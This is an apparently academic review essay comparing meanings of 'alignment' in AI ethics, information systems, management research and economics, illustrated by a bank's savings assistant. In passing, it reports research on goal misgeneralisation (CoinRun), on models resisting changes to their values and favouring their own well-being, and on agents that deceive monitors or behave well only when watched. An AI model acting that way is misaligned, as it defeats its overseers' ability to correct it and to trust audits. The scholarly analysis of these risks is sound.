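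No developer yet has a process that would clearly qualify as fair. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, in a 2025 article that their research group MINT summarises, examine crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning from human feedback and training on a written constitution. They conclude that when people reasonably disagree about a moral question, none of these methods gives enough reason to believe the AI's answer is correct, or enough political legitimacy to impose it. Großmann finds a fair process more plausible than a single correct set of values, but objects that it only moves the problem, because people must then agree on what is fair. He is right that the problem moves, but agreeing on a fair process may be easier than agreeing on values. For example, voters who will never agree about taxation often accept the result of the same election.

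### LaCroix's three axes

Travis LaCroix makes a more direct case for the organisational framing in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. He borrows the economists' account of principals and agents, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who give a task to an AI system are its principals, and the system is their agent.
2. Delegation can go wrong because the agent's objective differs from the principal's, or because the principal cannot see enough of what the agent is or does.
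3. An AI system usually has several principals who want different things. They include the people it affects as well as those who build, sell or use it.
4. Misalignment can therefore arise along three axes, which LaCroix calls objectives, information and principals. An improvement along one does not guarantee an improvement along the others.
5. Failures of information and conflicts between principals arise from secrecy, commercial incentives and unequal resources, as well as from technical limits.
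6. Alignment is therefore a problem of governance rather than engineering alone, and institutions have to keep managing it because nobody can solve it once and for all.

His main example is predictive policing, in which a police force uses software to decide where to send its officers. The force wants to reduce crime, but the software has no data on future crime and so relies on records of past arrests. These records partly measure where the police have been. Officers make more arrests in heavily policed areas, so the software marks those areas as high-risk, and the force sends more officers there, who make more arrests. This is a failure along the objectives axis. The arrest data also hide what the developers, the police and the residents do not know about each other, which is a failure of information. The residents are most affected but have the least opportunity to correct the software,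 which is a failure along the principals axis.

Großmann cites a more worrying result about the same technology. Ensign and colleagues (2018) showed that the feedback loop can run out of control even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go, because they still record more crime where they go more often. More accurate records alone would therefore not fix the problem.

LaCroix's axes help identify who could act on such a case. A regulator or a liability rule can change the objective, an auditor can reduce the information gap, and a public consultation can give residents some influence. He argues that Gabriel's two components leave out much of this, because choosing values and encoding them both concern the objectives axis.

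The argument depends heavily on the third premise. Most people affected by an AI system have delegated nothing to it, so they would not be principals in the economist's sense, nor are they under Anthropic's constitution. If LaCroix counts everyone affected as principals, every conflict of interest becomes a misalignment by definition. His choice is easier to defend for the police, who act on behalf of the residents, than for a private company whose product harms a passer-by. In the company's case, the argument assumes the standard of social alignment instead of establishing it.

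LaCroix also argues that nobody can measure how misaligned a system is when the objective is complex. To measure the gap between the system's formal objective and the true one, we would need a formal statement of the true objective, and if we had that, we could use it to train the system. This argument proves too much, because the tester who counted the savings assistant's bad recommendations needed no formula for good financial advice. She only had to recognise cases where the cheap fund fitted better. A count like this can show that one version is worse than another, although it misses the kinds of failure the tester did not think of.

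### A single principal with settled values

Suppose a woman owns an AI system, nobody else has any say in what it does, its actions affect only her, and she knows exactly what she wants. There are no conflicts between principals and there is no need for a fair process, but the system could still pursue something other than what she wants.

She might write a reward that leaves out something she cares about, as the designers of the CoastRunners agent did. Even if the reward is right, the system may learn the wrong goal from it. She could test the system, but Großmann reports a formal result by Agarwal (2026) that a finite number of observations cannot generally certify that a system is aligned across an unlimited range of inputs. Such results concern the worst case, and Großmann accepts that people may be able to verify a restricted system. A rival programme called *Guaranteed Safe AI* would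 combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a program that checks one against the other. Großmann replies that its guarantees are only as good as its model of the world.

LaCroix could accept all of this. He writes of governance rather than engineering *alone*, and says that his framework complements technical work. He also thinks that alignment is easier for a system with a narrow task and few principals, such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, and that the problem becomes less purely technical as systems become more general and affect more people. However, he also describes alignment as primarily socio-political, which does not follow from the three axes. If each axis can produce misalignment independently, solving the governance problem would not solve the engineering problem, or vice versa. For example, a regulator can require companies to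 prove that their models have no hidden goals, but the requirement is useless until someone invents a way to prove it.

### Goals that nobody programmed

According to LaCroix, one important difference between human and AI agents is that an employee brings her own interests to a job, whereas an AI agent "has no inherent values", because people program its objective function, the mathematical statement of what it should optimise. Misalignment then arises because nobody can write that function completely and correctly.

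Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, collect evidence that makes this picture hard to maintain. In experiments with the video game CoinRun, researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents avoided the obstacles skilfully but ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correctly specified as getting the coin, but the agents had learned to go right. Similarly, agents trained in a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner went to that corner and missed the cheese when it was elsewhere.

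Language models provide weaker evidence. Pierucci and colleagues describe a study in which researchers asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models chose more consistently, sometimes ranked their own well-being above that of humans, and were more opposed to changes in their values. In another study, which put moral dilemmas to about forty models, at least one model from each major provider behaved as if it were maximising a fairly stable moral utility. Consistent answers to a questionnaire, even answers that look like utility maximisation, do not prove that a model has goals that guide its actions.

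LaCroix is still right if "inherent" means only that an AI agent has no values before people build and train it. But he also equates the agent's values with its objective function, and the CoinRun agents had a correct objective function but the wrong goal. He assigns this kind of failure to the information axis because the principal cannot see inside the agent. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) went further, calling asymmetric information "the real cause" of a value-alignment problem. Better information would have helped the designers of the CoinRun agents discover the wrong goal, but the agents learned it because the training levels always put the coin at the right-hand end. LaCroix could repair his scheme by distinguishing the objective that people specify from the one that the system learns. This would assign more of the problem to engineers,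 although managers would still decide how many kinds of training level to pay for.

### Harm, and the whole made of aligned parts

Großmann opposes any definition that lets people infer misalignment from harm. He imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. People at the time would have been delighted. If Transformers later caused a disaster, anyone judging by consequences would have to reclassify the system as misaligned, although it had done just what everyone wanted. He compares this with the law of negligence, under which courts judge an action by what was knowable when the person acted. If every harmful result counts as misalignment, people can use the concept to explain any failure afterwards but not to predict one.

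This is an argument against part of Gabriel and Keeling's list, under which any assistant that breaks and harms its user is misaligned. It does not rule out social alignment, because people can set a social standard in advance. For example, the rule "Never recommend a fund when a cheaper one carries the same risk" protects the customer rather than the bank, and a tester can check before launch whether an assistant follows it. But a standard covering all of society would require developers to predict how society will respond, which Großmann thinks is practically impossible.

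His second argument is that alignment "does not compose", meaning that a system made of aligned parts may not be aligned as a whole. For example, 100,000 savers in a fund might each have an assistant with orders to sell at the first sign of trouble. If a rumour spreads and the assistants all sell within a minute, the fund collapses and every saver loses money, even though each assistant did what its owner wanted.

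Großmann also cites experiments by Nakamura and colleagues (2026), who gave agents a shared cooperative objective and let them communicate privately. This could lead the agents to pursue conflicting goals and made the group perform worse. In work by De Marzo and colleagues (2026), the tendency to conform drove populations of agents towards the opposite of their own default positions. A third study Großmann cites, by Shen and colleagues, compares single agents with organisations of agents. He concedes that these studies use different notions of alignment and that none established that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so the results could partly reflect flaws in individual agents. The general point does not depend on these studies, because testing one assistant cannot show how many others will sell at the same moment.

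Großmann concludes that model-level alignment is not sufficient for a safe society. A defender of the narrow definition may answer that alignment is meant to prevent catastrophes, not every undesirable effect. Großmann replies that this assumes people can identify catastrophic risks in advance, but small changes can grow unexpectedly in a complex society. Others object that perfect alignment is unnecessary if approximate alignment works well enough. He answers that even rare failures add up at scale. A system with one serious failure per million conversations would have 1,000 a day if it held a billion conversations daily.

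If he is right, societies need remedies that go well beyond training better models. He recommends that institutions monitor the effects of AI after release, and that developers and affected institutions prepare to respond together, for example if AI agents overwhelm a public body with applications. He can recommend this without widening the meaning of "alignment", and his warning that aligned systems can do harm together depends on the narrow meaning, because it would be a contradiction if the word already covered good outcomes for society.

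Großmann does not keep to this usage throughout. He says that McKinlay and colleagues' definition of value alignment as an ongoing process is closer to his own view. On that definition, much of what he wants institutions to do would be alignment work. He can recommend this work whatever it is called, but if he adopts the wider meaning, he can no longer say that alignment has been achieved but is not enough.

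### Six problems in place of one

If one word causes this much trouble, researchers could stop using it. In an essay on the problem with the word "alignment", Grietzer (2024), writing for the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation, lists six problems that different people call "the alignment problem":

- **P1:** preventing a takeover by AI agents that have come to optimise for something of their own
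- **P2:** making the way AI processes information, or reasons, intelligible to people
- **P3:** making AI good at solving problems as the user or designer specifies them
- **P4:** ensuring that AI strengthens human agency and does not erode it
- **P5:** getting advanced agents to learn a human utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes by how much people want them
- **P6:** ensuring that AI leads to good outcomes for society as a whole in the long term

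P1, P3 and P6 resemble the three ideals that Jha and colleagues later found in the technical literature. Grietzer objects to the single word "alignment" because it hides people's theories about how these problems are related. Many mainstream AI researchers regard progress on P3 as alignment work, while researchers concerned about takeover dismiss it as ordinary product development with a safety label. Both sides could make progress by stating how they think P3 relates to P1, but the shared word allows them to argue instead about who is doing "real" alignment.

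Grietzer mainly criticises a view he calls the Berkeley Model, after a research group at the University of California. It reduces all six problems to P5. On this view, an AI that has learned human values is safe and beneficial, and one that has not will try to take over. Grietzer finds both claims implausible. People treat their friends well without knowing everything their friends care about, so complete knowledge of someone's values is not necessary. It is not sufficient either, because a system can understand what people value without caring about it. The model also leaves out the economic setting. Peter Eckersley, the institute's late founder, feared that markets would favour powerful systems that maximise profit at the public's expense.

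Grietzer declines to add an "institutional alignment problem" to the list because the phrase suggests that designing a good institution means getting people to carry out a goal that someone has already chosen for them. He prefers two complementary lines of work: technical safety engineering and the reform of institutions that develop, use and govern AI. For the second, he draws on the "capabilities" approach of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, who judge institutions by what people are actually able to do and be.

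Separate names would have helped at the bank, where one person could have said that the assistant failed at P3 and another that it failed at P6. But they would not end the dispute, because somebody would still have to decide which of the six problems to fund first, and the old disagreement about causes would return. The word "alignment" is also established in research programmes, and in law through the EU's AI Act, so a more realistic proposal is that people who write it should say which problem they mean.

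### Designing AI and institutions together

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, including Gabriel, instead widen the term in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025). They want to simultaneously align AI systems and the institutions around them with what people value. They share Grietzer's worry about vagueness and warn that "sociotechnical alignment" may become an umbrella term that gives developers and policymakers little guidance, so they try to be more specific about what goes wrong.

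Values get lost as they pass from one level of society to the next. For example, a user wants meaningful connection with other people, but the recommender system records her engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. Edelman and colleagues also attribute failure to shared goals, which can be hard to express, as when a debate about schools becomes a debate about test scores, and to laws, which take years to change while technology changes quickly.

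Edelman and colleagues propose a remedy, a "thick" model of value, which is a structured description of why something matters to a person and how it relates to her other values. A ranking of preferences does not show whether a person chose something out of conviction or addiction, and a written principle leaves the AI to interpret the words. A thick model is meant to separate real values from passing impulses, so that an assistant would not mistake compulsive scrolling for something a person values, such as friendship. They acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

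Edelman and colleagues' diagnosis includes two different failures. A thick model is more useful when an institution serves people badly because it misunderstands what they want than when it understands but has a reason to do something else. The bank's customer asked for something cheap and safe, and the product team that promoted the expensive fund did not need a richer description of her values. Edelman and colleagues also propose new economic mechanisms and regulatory institutions. A clear record of the customer's values might help a regulator prove that the bank ignored them, but the regulator would also need the power to fine the bank.

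*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, widens the definition in a different way. It would include developing systems that actively support human and ecological flourishing while remaining safe and cooperative. A model can satisfy a long list of safety rules and still flatter its users or distract them. The paper compares alignment research with psychology, which concentrated on illness for most of the twentieth century before psychologists began to study well-being. Laukkonen and colleagues intend positive alignment to accompany safety work, not replace it.

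This mainly adds to what the AI system must do. Organisations are involved because someone must decide what flourishing is, and Laukkonen and colleagues want many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one company or government. They anticipate the objection that an AI which promotes the good life will be paternalistic, steering people towards values that its makers consider good for them. They answer that users and communities should choose the goals themselves. One person could choose a system that simply follows instructions, and another could authorise a system to remind her of her long-term plans. This answer works best when the user controls the system. A bank customer can't choose the goals that the bank sets in its assistant's system prompt, so her freedom to define her own flourishing depends on rules that bind the bank.

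### Institutions for developers and institutions for agents

Some proposals use "institution" in a sense that has little to do with managing companies. Pierucci and colleagues argue that training cannot guarantee good behaviour once AI agents act in groups, and that people should govern the agents much as societies govern people. They propose a "governance graph", a formal description of who may act, what monitors can observe, what consequences each action has, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. While the agents are running, the system rewards compliance and punishes violations, so that following the rules becomes each agent's best option. Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, applies the word even to competition between the modules inside a single AI system.

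These institutions govern software, whereas LaCroix's review boards, audits and liability rules govern the people who make and sell it. Pierucci and colleagues define their goal as making agents behave according to the preferences of the humans who design the system, which is close to intent alignment for a group. Suppose the bank replaced its assistant with a team of agents and punished any agent that failed to promote the expensive fund. Even if the governance graph worked perfectly, customers would still pay ten times as much as they needed to.

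The approach could help in the case of the 100,000 savers, where no individual assistant was at fault and a rule limiting simultaneous sales might have saved the fund. But an agent that can deceive its trainers may also be able to deceive the monitors, so Pierucci and colleagues present the approach as a complement to training. Someone must also write the rules and decide what counts as a violation. If the bank does both, its customers have to rely on an outside authority to check whose interests the rules protect.

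## What alignment means in information systems and management research

Managers and business schools applied the word "alignment" to computers long before anyone applied it to the goals of AI systems. In information systems research, it has traditionally meant the fit between a company's information technology (IT) and its business. If a bank plans to attract customers with cheap online accounts but spends its technology budget on equipment for its branches, its IT and its business are misaligned, even if the equipment works.

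Benbya, Leidner and Preston (2019), in *MIS Quarterly Research Curation on Information Systems Alignment*, surveyed articles on alignment in MIS Quarterly, a major journal in the field. They found 67 articles by keyword and discarded those that mentioned alignment only in passing. With a later update, the collection covers 34 articles published between the journal's founding and July 2023. The earliest, from the 1980s, mostly reported surveys in which IT executives named alignment as one of their main concerns. Later researchers studied planning, company structure and culture, and after 2000 they increasingly asked whether alignment makes companies perform better.

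Benbya and colleagues distinguish three types of alignment. Strategic alignment, the most studied, is the fit between a company's IT strategy and its business strategy. Operational alignment is the fit between its IT infrastructure and its everyday processes. Social alignment consists of shared values, communication and understanding between business and IT executives. It is unrelated to social alignment in the AI sense, since executives can understand each other and still plan to overcharge their customers.

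The evidence that alignment improves company performance is mixed. A 2014 meta-analysis by Gerow and colleagues found that better-aligned companies generally performed better, but that strategic alignment was sometimes associated with worse performance. This might happen if a company puts so much effort into planning that it neglects its actual work, or if top managers agree on a strategy without involving the middle managers who have to carry it out.

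Researchers in this tradition therefore tend to judge alignment by how well the organisation performs. They also increasingly treat it as a continuous process, because IT and business strategy keep changing in response to each other. McKinlay and colleagues reached a similar view of value alignment from the computer science literature. But Benbya and colleagues also conclude that periods of misalignment can be beneficial, because they prompt people to adjust. That conclusion is reasonable for a bank's software but would be dangerous to apply to the projects Yudkowsky had in mind, which might not survive their first serious mistake.

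### The older meaning applied to AI

Some information systems researchers now define AI alignment as fitting AI to an organisation's requirements. For example, a hospital aligning software that extracts diagnoses from doctors' notes would have to connect it to patient records, comply with the rules on medical devices, and make sure that doctors can understand and check the results. The definition treats AI as part of a sociotechnical system, and it includes safety whenever the organisation requires it. Law and professional duty make a hospital likely to require safety, but a bank that wants to sell its expensive fund could, under the same definition, align its savings assistant by making it more effective at persuading customers to buy that fund.

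The older meaning is even clearer in research on business strategy. *Strategic Alignment of Artificial Intelligence Capabilities with Business Strategy and Value Creation* (Ikart, 2026) narrowed 1,688 publications to 79 and concluded that AI creates value only in combination with suitable processes, governance and culture. *Strategic Misalignment of AI and Digital Transformation (DT) in Organizations* (Feroz, 2026) attributes AI's underperformance mainly to weak alignment across strategy, structure, governance and culture, and only secondarily to technology.

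The AI failures that Feroz blames on management are projects that deliver less than the company hoped. They are easy to mistake for evidence supporting the organisational framing, but bad management may well explain why a chatbot saves no money without explaining why another chatbot deceives its users.

These papers share little more than the word "alignment" with the technical literature. One test of whether two papers address the same problem is whether a solution to one would help with the other. If engineers could guarantee that models never learn the wrong goal, many companies would still buy AI that their departments could not agree how to use. A committee that brought those departments together would not be able to detect a hidden goal in a model. *Aligning Conflicting Manager Interests When Implementing Gen-Ai Initiatives Front-To-Back* (2025), a guide for executives in financial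 services, also shares little more than the word, since it is about aligning the interests of managers.

Other papers are harder to classify. *Moral (Mis-)alignment in AI* (2026) examines the match between a user's moral values and those of an AI system. It draws on Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of how people differ in their moral intuitions, and on research showing that people tend to trust those who seem to share their values. Its subject is close to Gabriel's, but it focuses on how a match affects people's trust, reliance and acceptance of decisions. A customer might trust an assistant because it seems to share her values and still lose €1,700 by taking its advice.

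*Relationship Between Trust in the Artificial Intelligence Creator and Trust in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping, 2024) and *When Talk and Walk Diverge* (Ghasemaghaei, 2026) also report experiments with trust as the outcome. The second studies AI recommendations that contradict an organisation's stated policy, a problem that computer scientists would recognise. For example, a bank might promise the cheapest suitable fund while its AI assistant recommends another. Training the assistant better could remove this mismatch.

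### Human values in the field's journals

In *Artificial Intelligence Value Alignment Principles* (2021), Han and Nikou searched eight leading information systems journals and five that specialise in AI for work on AI and human values from 2000 to 2020. They started from principles proposed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, under which an AI should aim only to realise human values, begin uncertain about what these are, and learn them by observing people.

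The search found 327 articles, of which Han and Nikou kept 25. Most of these dealt with technical problems, such as classifying patents or detecting credit-card fraud. Very few discussed the effects of AI on people, organisations or society, and none approached human values as Han and Nikou did. They concluded that technical and managerial questions dominated the field's work on AI, and that the field had contributed too little to understanding human values and how to align AI with them.

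Their method probably made the gap look larger than it was. They required articles to match their search terms exactly and excluded those that focused mainly on ethics. They could therefore have left out an article about fairness or accountability even if it discussed who should choose an AI system's values. The search also ended two years before ChatGPT appeared.

Newer reviews cover neighbouring subjects. *Responsible artificial intelligence governance* (2025) sorts practices into structural, relational and procedural (roughly, who decides, how people work together, and what steps they follow). Danilova and Klotz, in *Managing responsible AI in organizations*, reviewed 28 empirical studies on responsible AI and management. McKinlay and colleagues reviewed value alignment directly, but in computer science. None of the three repeats Han and Nikou's search, so it is hard to say how far the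 field has since filled the gap. The field has clearly produced more work on how organisations should govern AI, but that is a different subject from what the AI should value.

### Hidden information during adoption

Kaltenpoth and Müller (2025) try to connect the field with technical alignment more directly. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* presents LLM ATLAS, a framework for organisations that adopt large language models, in which the adopting organisation is the principal and the model is its agent. They define the alignment problem as a difference between what an AI system does and what its designers intended or its users expected. Their main examples are false statements and social bias, so their meaning is close to what Jha and colleagues call task reliability. They also argue that companies have a commercial reason to care about alignment, because users usually blame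 the company, not the model, when a chatbot fails.

The framework uses two types of information asymmetry. Hidden characteristics are facts about the agent that the principal does not know before engaging it. The standard example is a used car, whose quality the buyer cannot judge. The buyer can investigate (screening), or the seller can provide information (signalling). Hidden actions are things the agent does afterwards that the principal cannot check. The principal can respond by watching the agent (monitoring) or by rewarding it for good work, which Kaltenpoth and Müller call bonding by incentives.

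Kaltenpoth and Müller divide adoption into five phases, look for an information asymmetry in each, and search reviews of alignment research for methods that could reduce it.

| Phase | What the adopting organisation cannot see | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the business problem | Nothing directly related to alignment | None |
| Acquiring and preparing data | Errors and bias in datasets too large to read (hidden characteristics) | Documentation from the people who made the dataset; data with answers that people have written or checked; the organisation's own analysis |
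| Selecting a model | What the model learned in pre-training (hidden characteristics) | Published test results and documentation; the organisation's own tests, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour |
| Developing the model | What the model learns from further training (hidden actions) | Careful prompts; answers based on retrieved documents; training on good examples or human preferences; repeated tests |
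| Deploying and monitoring it | Whether the model behaves as intended in use (hidden actions) | A second model that supervises the first; rules that limit which words the model can choose |

The bank could use this as a checklist. Before choosing a model, it would read the developer's documentation and test the model with its own questions about savings. While building the assistant, it could make the model consult an up-to-date list of fees before answering. After launch, a second model could compare each recommendation with that list and block any that named an unnecessarily expensive fund. This would probably catch the habit the model picked up in post-training.

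It would not catch the product team that told the assistant to promote the house fund. That decision belongs to the first phase, in which a data scientist collects requirements from various people in the organisation. Kaltenpoth and Müller call this phase essential but find no agency problem in it that bears directly on alignment. They can say this only because they treat the organisation as a single principal. If the sales department wants high fees and the directors have promised customers low ones, there is an agency problem before the bank has looked at a model.

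Kaltenpoth and Müller illustrate hidden actions with such a conflict. Project managers who work with little supervision and have a deadline to meet will probably deliver poor software rather than miss it, and a bonus based on user satisfaction could change this. The manager who released the savings assistant on schedule fits this description. But when Kaltenpoth and Müller apply the idea to AI, they treat the model as the agent and leave the manager out of the analysis.

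LLM ATLAS also overlooks the developer's role as seller. In the used-car market, the seller knows about the car's faults and has a reason to hide them. When a bank considers licensing a language model, the model is more like the car, and the developer is the one who writes the documentation, chooses which test results to publish and wants to make the sale. LLM ATLAS counts these documents as signals that reduce the information asymmetry, but doesn't consider why a developer might leave something out. The bank's own tests are better protection because the developer doesn't control them.

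The comparison between training and a bonus also has limits. A bonus gives a project manager a reason to act differently without changing his desire for money. Training changes the model itself, and as the CoinRun experiments showed, a correct reward can still produce an agent with the wrong goal. The bank therefore can't assume that a model will behave well because it was rewarded for good behaviour in training.

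Kaltenpoth and Müller present their framework as a first version. They based it on existing literature reviews and have not tried it out in an organisation. They plan a fuller review and a website where others can contribute. Despite its gaps, LLM ATLAS meets the test for a shared problem, because a better way to examine what a model has learned would improve several rows of the table, and some of the table's methods come directly from computer science.

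Computer scientists have also borrowed in the other direction. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a user's prompt as an implicit contract that the model accepts or rejects through its output. The contract is incomplete because no user can list everything that would make an answer unacceptable. A rule against hate speech, for instance, may still leave room for subtler bias. This problem differs slightly from the one in LLM ATLAS, because a bank could observe everything its assistant did and still have failed to tell it what to do when two funds have the same fee.

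### Control and accountability

*Taming artificial intelligence* (Grote, Parker and Crowston, 2026), a theoretical article in the Academy of Management Review, is about aligning people's control with their accountability. A person has control when she understands what is happening, can predict what will happen next, and can influence it. She is accountable if she must explain and justify her conduct to others, such as an employer, a regulator or a court, who can judge it and may impose consequences.

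In their view, the same people should have both control and accountability, because control enables them to prevent harm and accountability motivates them to do it. A doctor who has to justify a diagnosis that she based on a system she does not understand is accountable without enough control. The reverse happens when a company can change the system but never has to answer for the system's errors. These two problems often occur together, because people in control can pass the blame to people who are not.

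The right arrangement depends on how far an AI system acts and adapts by itself. Grote and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- **Low autonomy.** Users can understand the system and override it, so they are accountable for the outcomes. The people who build it are accountable for making this possible, for instance by providing explanations.
- **Medium autonomy.** Users can no longer understand the system, so accountability for its use moves to those who build it. They can stop it from learning further once it is accurate enough, or choose simpler methods. When teams built social chatbots for Amazon's Alexa, most relied on scripted rules instead of large language models, which helped them keep conversations socially acceptable.
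- **High autonomy.** Even the people who build the system cannot fully understand or predict it. They can restrict the conditions in which it operates, for example by allowing a face-recognition system to judge only well-lit photographs. If senior managers push them to the limit of what is possible without adequate testing and monitoring, accountability belongs with the senior managers.

Grote and colleagues state their theory as six propositions. The first two are that aligning control with accountability reduces risk, and that people are more likely to achieve this if they consider a system's autonomy early. The rest are that, to reach agreement, the people and organisations involved should set the rules together, look for solutions that benefit all of them, share information and try to see each other's point of view, and accept accountability as a common norm. Grote and colleagues cite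 a case in which researchers and a public health agency developed a tool for tracing Covid-19 contacts. After long consultation, they chose a model that everyone could understand over a slightly more accurate but far more complex one.

The theory applies best to the bank manager who knew about the 120 bad recommendations. He controlled the launch, and if he had to show his directors the test results and justify his decision, he would have more reason to wait for the fix. The theory would also protect employees from blame for the assistant's mistakes if they have to approve hundreds of its recommendations a day with no time to check them. Grote and colleagues want to align people's responsibilities rather than a model's goals, but like alignment researchers, they want to stop an AI system from doing what nobody intended.

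The theory is less useful when somebody did intend the outcome. The product team that promoted the expensive fund controlled the system prompt and was accountable to sales directors, who were delighted with the results. Control and accountability were aligned, but the customer still lost her money. Grote and colleagues acknowledge that they don't consider what an organisation uses AI for, only the conditions under which it can achieve its purpose. They take account of people such as bank clients indirectly, by assuming that better-aligned control and accountability will help to avoid undesired outcomes. Whether it does depends on who decides which outcomes are undesired.

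They are also optimistic about power, and hope that strong parties will share control once they realise that cooperation brings better results and reduces risks to their reputation. But in two of their own examples, Tesla resisted the American road safety regulator's attempts to learn exactly how its Autopilot system worked, and Uber has refused to disclose the algorithms it uses to match and evaluate its drivers. A company that benefits from secrecy may not give it up in a negotiation, however well the other side understands its point of view. Nobody has yet tested the six propositions, as the authors say, so we don't know how often a shared norm would be enough.

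### Norms for groups of people and agents

Rules about who is accountable may not be enough when many AI agents and people work together, because nobody can foresee every situation. *Guardrails for Human-AI Ecologies* (Grisold, Berente and Seidel, MIS Quarterly, 2025) proposes managing such groups through social norms. It combines research on norms with predictive processing, a theory in which an agent constantly predicts what will happen and revises its expectations when it is wrong.

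Suppose a bank's human advisers and AI agents both deal with customers, and the agents normally stop writing to a customer once an adviser takes over. Everyone expects this and acts accordingly, which strengthens the norm. Then an adviser falls ill in the middle of a case, and one agent resumes writing to the customer, which surprises the adviser's colleagues. If they find this helpful, they will come to expect it, and the agents may learn to do it whenever an adviser is absent, creating a new norm that nobody wrote down.

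The next norm to emerge might be harmful. For example, agents might begin to waive identity checks for impatient customers because no one objected the first time. Grisold and colleagues therefore recommend that managers encode some norms from the start, set guardrails that reflect the organisation's values, monitor the norms that emerge, and intervene when necessary. The published version addresses these principles to developers as well as managers and emphasises designing agents to be predictable.

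This approach leaves more room for improvisation than the governance graph of Pierucci and colleagues, which specifies in advance what each action will lead to. It also addresses the problem Großmann raised, that a group can go wrong even if each member is aligned. But people need more from an agent than predictability. An assistant that recommends the 2 per cent fund to every customer is perfectly predictable. The customer depends on the guardrails for protection, and under this approach the managers who set them may also want to sell the fund.

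### Developers' incentives and loss of control

These works suggest that researchers in the field cover management in the adopting organisation well but take the model as given, so they say little about developers' incentives or about losing control of AI. Their work on management fills a gap that computer scientists have left. For example, MIS Quarterly's *Managing AI*, a call for papers that preceded ChatGPT, noted that businesses were unsure how to manage the technology. A 2025 issue of MIS Quarterly Executive, a sister journal for practitioners, included an article on how the Danish Business Authority keeps evaluating its AI systems after introducing them.

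The field's interest has shifted to AI agents, but it still focuses on the organisations that adopt them. In July 2026 the Journal of Management Information Systems invited papers for a special issue, *Agentic Organizations*. The editors want to know what organisations should delegate to AI agents, how people can detect failures before they spread, and when human oversight is real rather than symbolic. They suggest that organisations draw up "delegation contracts", which would set out what an agent may do, who monitors it, who can overrule it, and how to put things right afterwards. None of the call's 18 illustrative research questions concerns the incentives of the companies that train the models, although the editors mention vendors among those who may share accountability.

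The field does not always take the model as given. LLM ATLAS includes a phase in which the organisation trains the model further, and the teams in the Alexa example chose which kind of system to build. However, a bank that uses a commercial model through the developer's interface has fewer options.

Other clear exceptions address developers' incentives. In *Exploring the Impact of Rewards on Developers' Proactive AI Accountability Behavior*, Nguyen, Lins and colleagues (2024) began a study of whether rewards encourage the people who build AI systems to take responsibility for them without being told to. Grote and colleagues consider senior managers who want a competitive advantage, and mention a safety researcher who left OpenAI days after it launched GPT-4o. There is also enough research on the power of the largest technology companies for a literature review, *Unpacking Big tech power*.

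Most of these exceptions leave out competition between AI companies. In this literature, "developers" often means programmers and data scientists rather than the companies that employ them, so a study of developers' rewards may explain why an engineer reports a fault but not why the company releases the model anyway. Grote and colleagues cover the company's senior managers but leave market pressures and legal requirements to future research. The omission matters for their remedy, because a chief executive who accepts full accountability may still release a model early if she expects a rival to do so first.

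This literature also discusses loss of control, but usually in a different sense from the one that worries researchers such as Yudkowsky. Grote and colleagues write that people may be approaching a point where nobody fully controls some AI systems, by which they mean that the systems are too complex and changeable to understand or predict. The Journal of Management Information Systems editors warn of agents that pursue local subgoals at the expense of the organisation's objectives, which a computer scientist would recognise as an alignment problem, and of errors that spread from one system to another. Neither work discusses a model that behaves well because it has detected that someone is watching. Logs, audits and human approval would all be less reliable against such a model, because they would rely on records of behaviour that the model had adapted to the inspection.

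## Economic models of developers and the systems they build

Management researchers say little about why a developer might release a model too early, but economists have long studied such decisions, usually starting from the principal-agent model. LaCroix uses this model in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, and Kaltenpoth and Müller adapt it in LLM ATLAS for organisations that adopt LLMs.

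### A chain of delegation

In the textbook version, an agent chooses an action *a*, such as how carefully to work, at a personal cost *c*(*a*). The action and luck together produce a result *x*. The principal sees the result but not the action, so she can only make the agent's pay, *w*(*x*), depend on the result. She keeps *x* − *w*(*x*), and the agent keeps *w*(*x*) − *c*(*a*). If E stands for the average over good and bad luck, the agent will do what she wants when two conditions hold:

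- **Participation:** E[*w*(*x*) | *a*] − *c*(*a*) ≥ *u*, where *u* is what the agent could earn elsewhere.
- **Incentive compatibility:** E[*w*(*x*) | *a*] − *c*(*a*) ≥ E[*w*(*x*) | *b*] − *c*(*b*) for every other action *b*, so the agent does best for himself by doing what the principal wants.

Suppose careful work costs an electrician an extra €200 of effort and raises his chance of passing an inspection from 60% to 90%. A bonus *B* for passing makes care worthwhile if 0.9*B* − 200 ≥ 0.6*B*, so *B* must be at least €667. If the inspectors are lax and careless work passes 80% of the time, the bonus must be €2,000. The principal has to pay more for good behaviour when she can infer less about the agent's work.

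Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, want to govern AI agents with incentive-compatible rules. In their example, two greedy agents share a cake. If one cuts and the other chooses first, each gets half, although neither cares about equality. This method changes the rules but not the agents' goals, so the designer has to know what those goals are. The CoinRun agents, which ran to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin, show that a designer can easily be wrong about this.

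An AI product involves at least two acts of delegation. Society allows a developer to build AI, expecting some benefit, and the developer delegates tasks to a model. Let *m* be the model's behaviour, *W*(*m*) its value to society, *P*(*m*) the developer's profit, and *G*(*m*) the goal the model has learned. If engineers solve the developer's problem completely, *G* equals *P* and the model behaves in the most profitable way, *m*ₚ. Society would prefer the behaviour that maximises *W*, *m*ᵥᵥ. Society therefore loses *W*(*m*ᵥᵥ) − *W*(*m*ₚ), and better training cannot reduce this loss because it does not depend on *G*.

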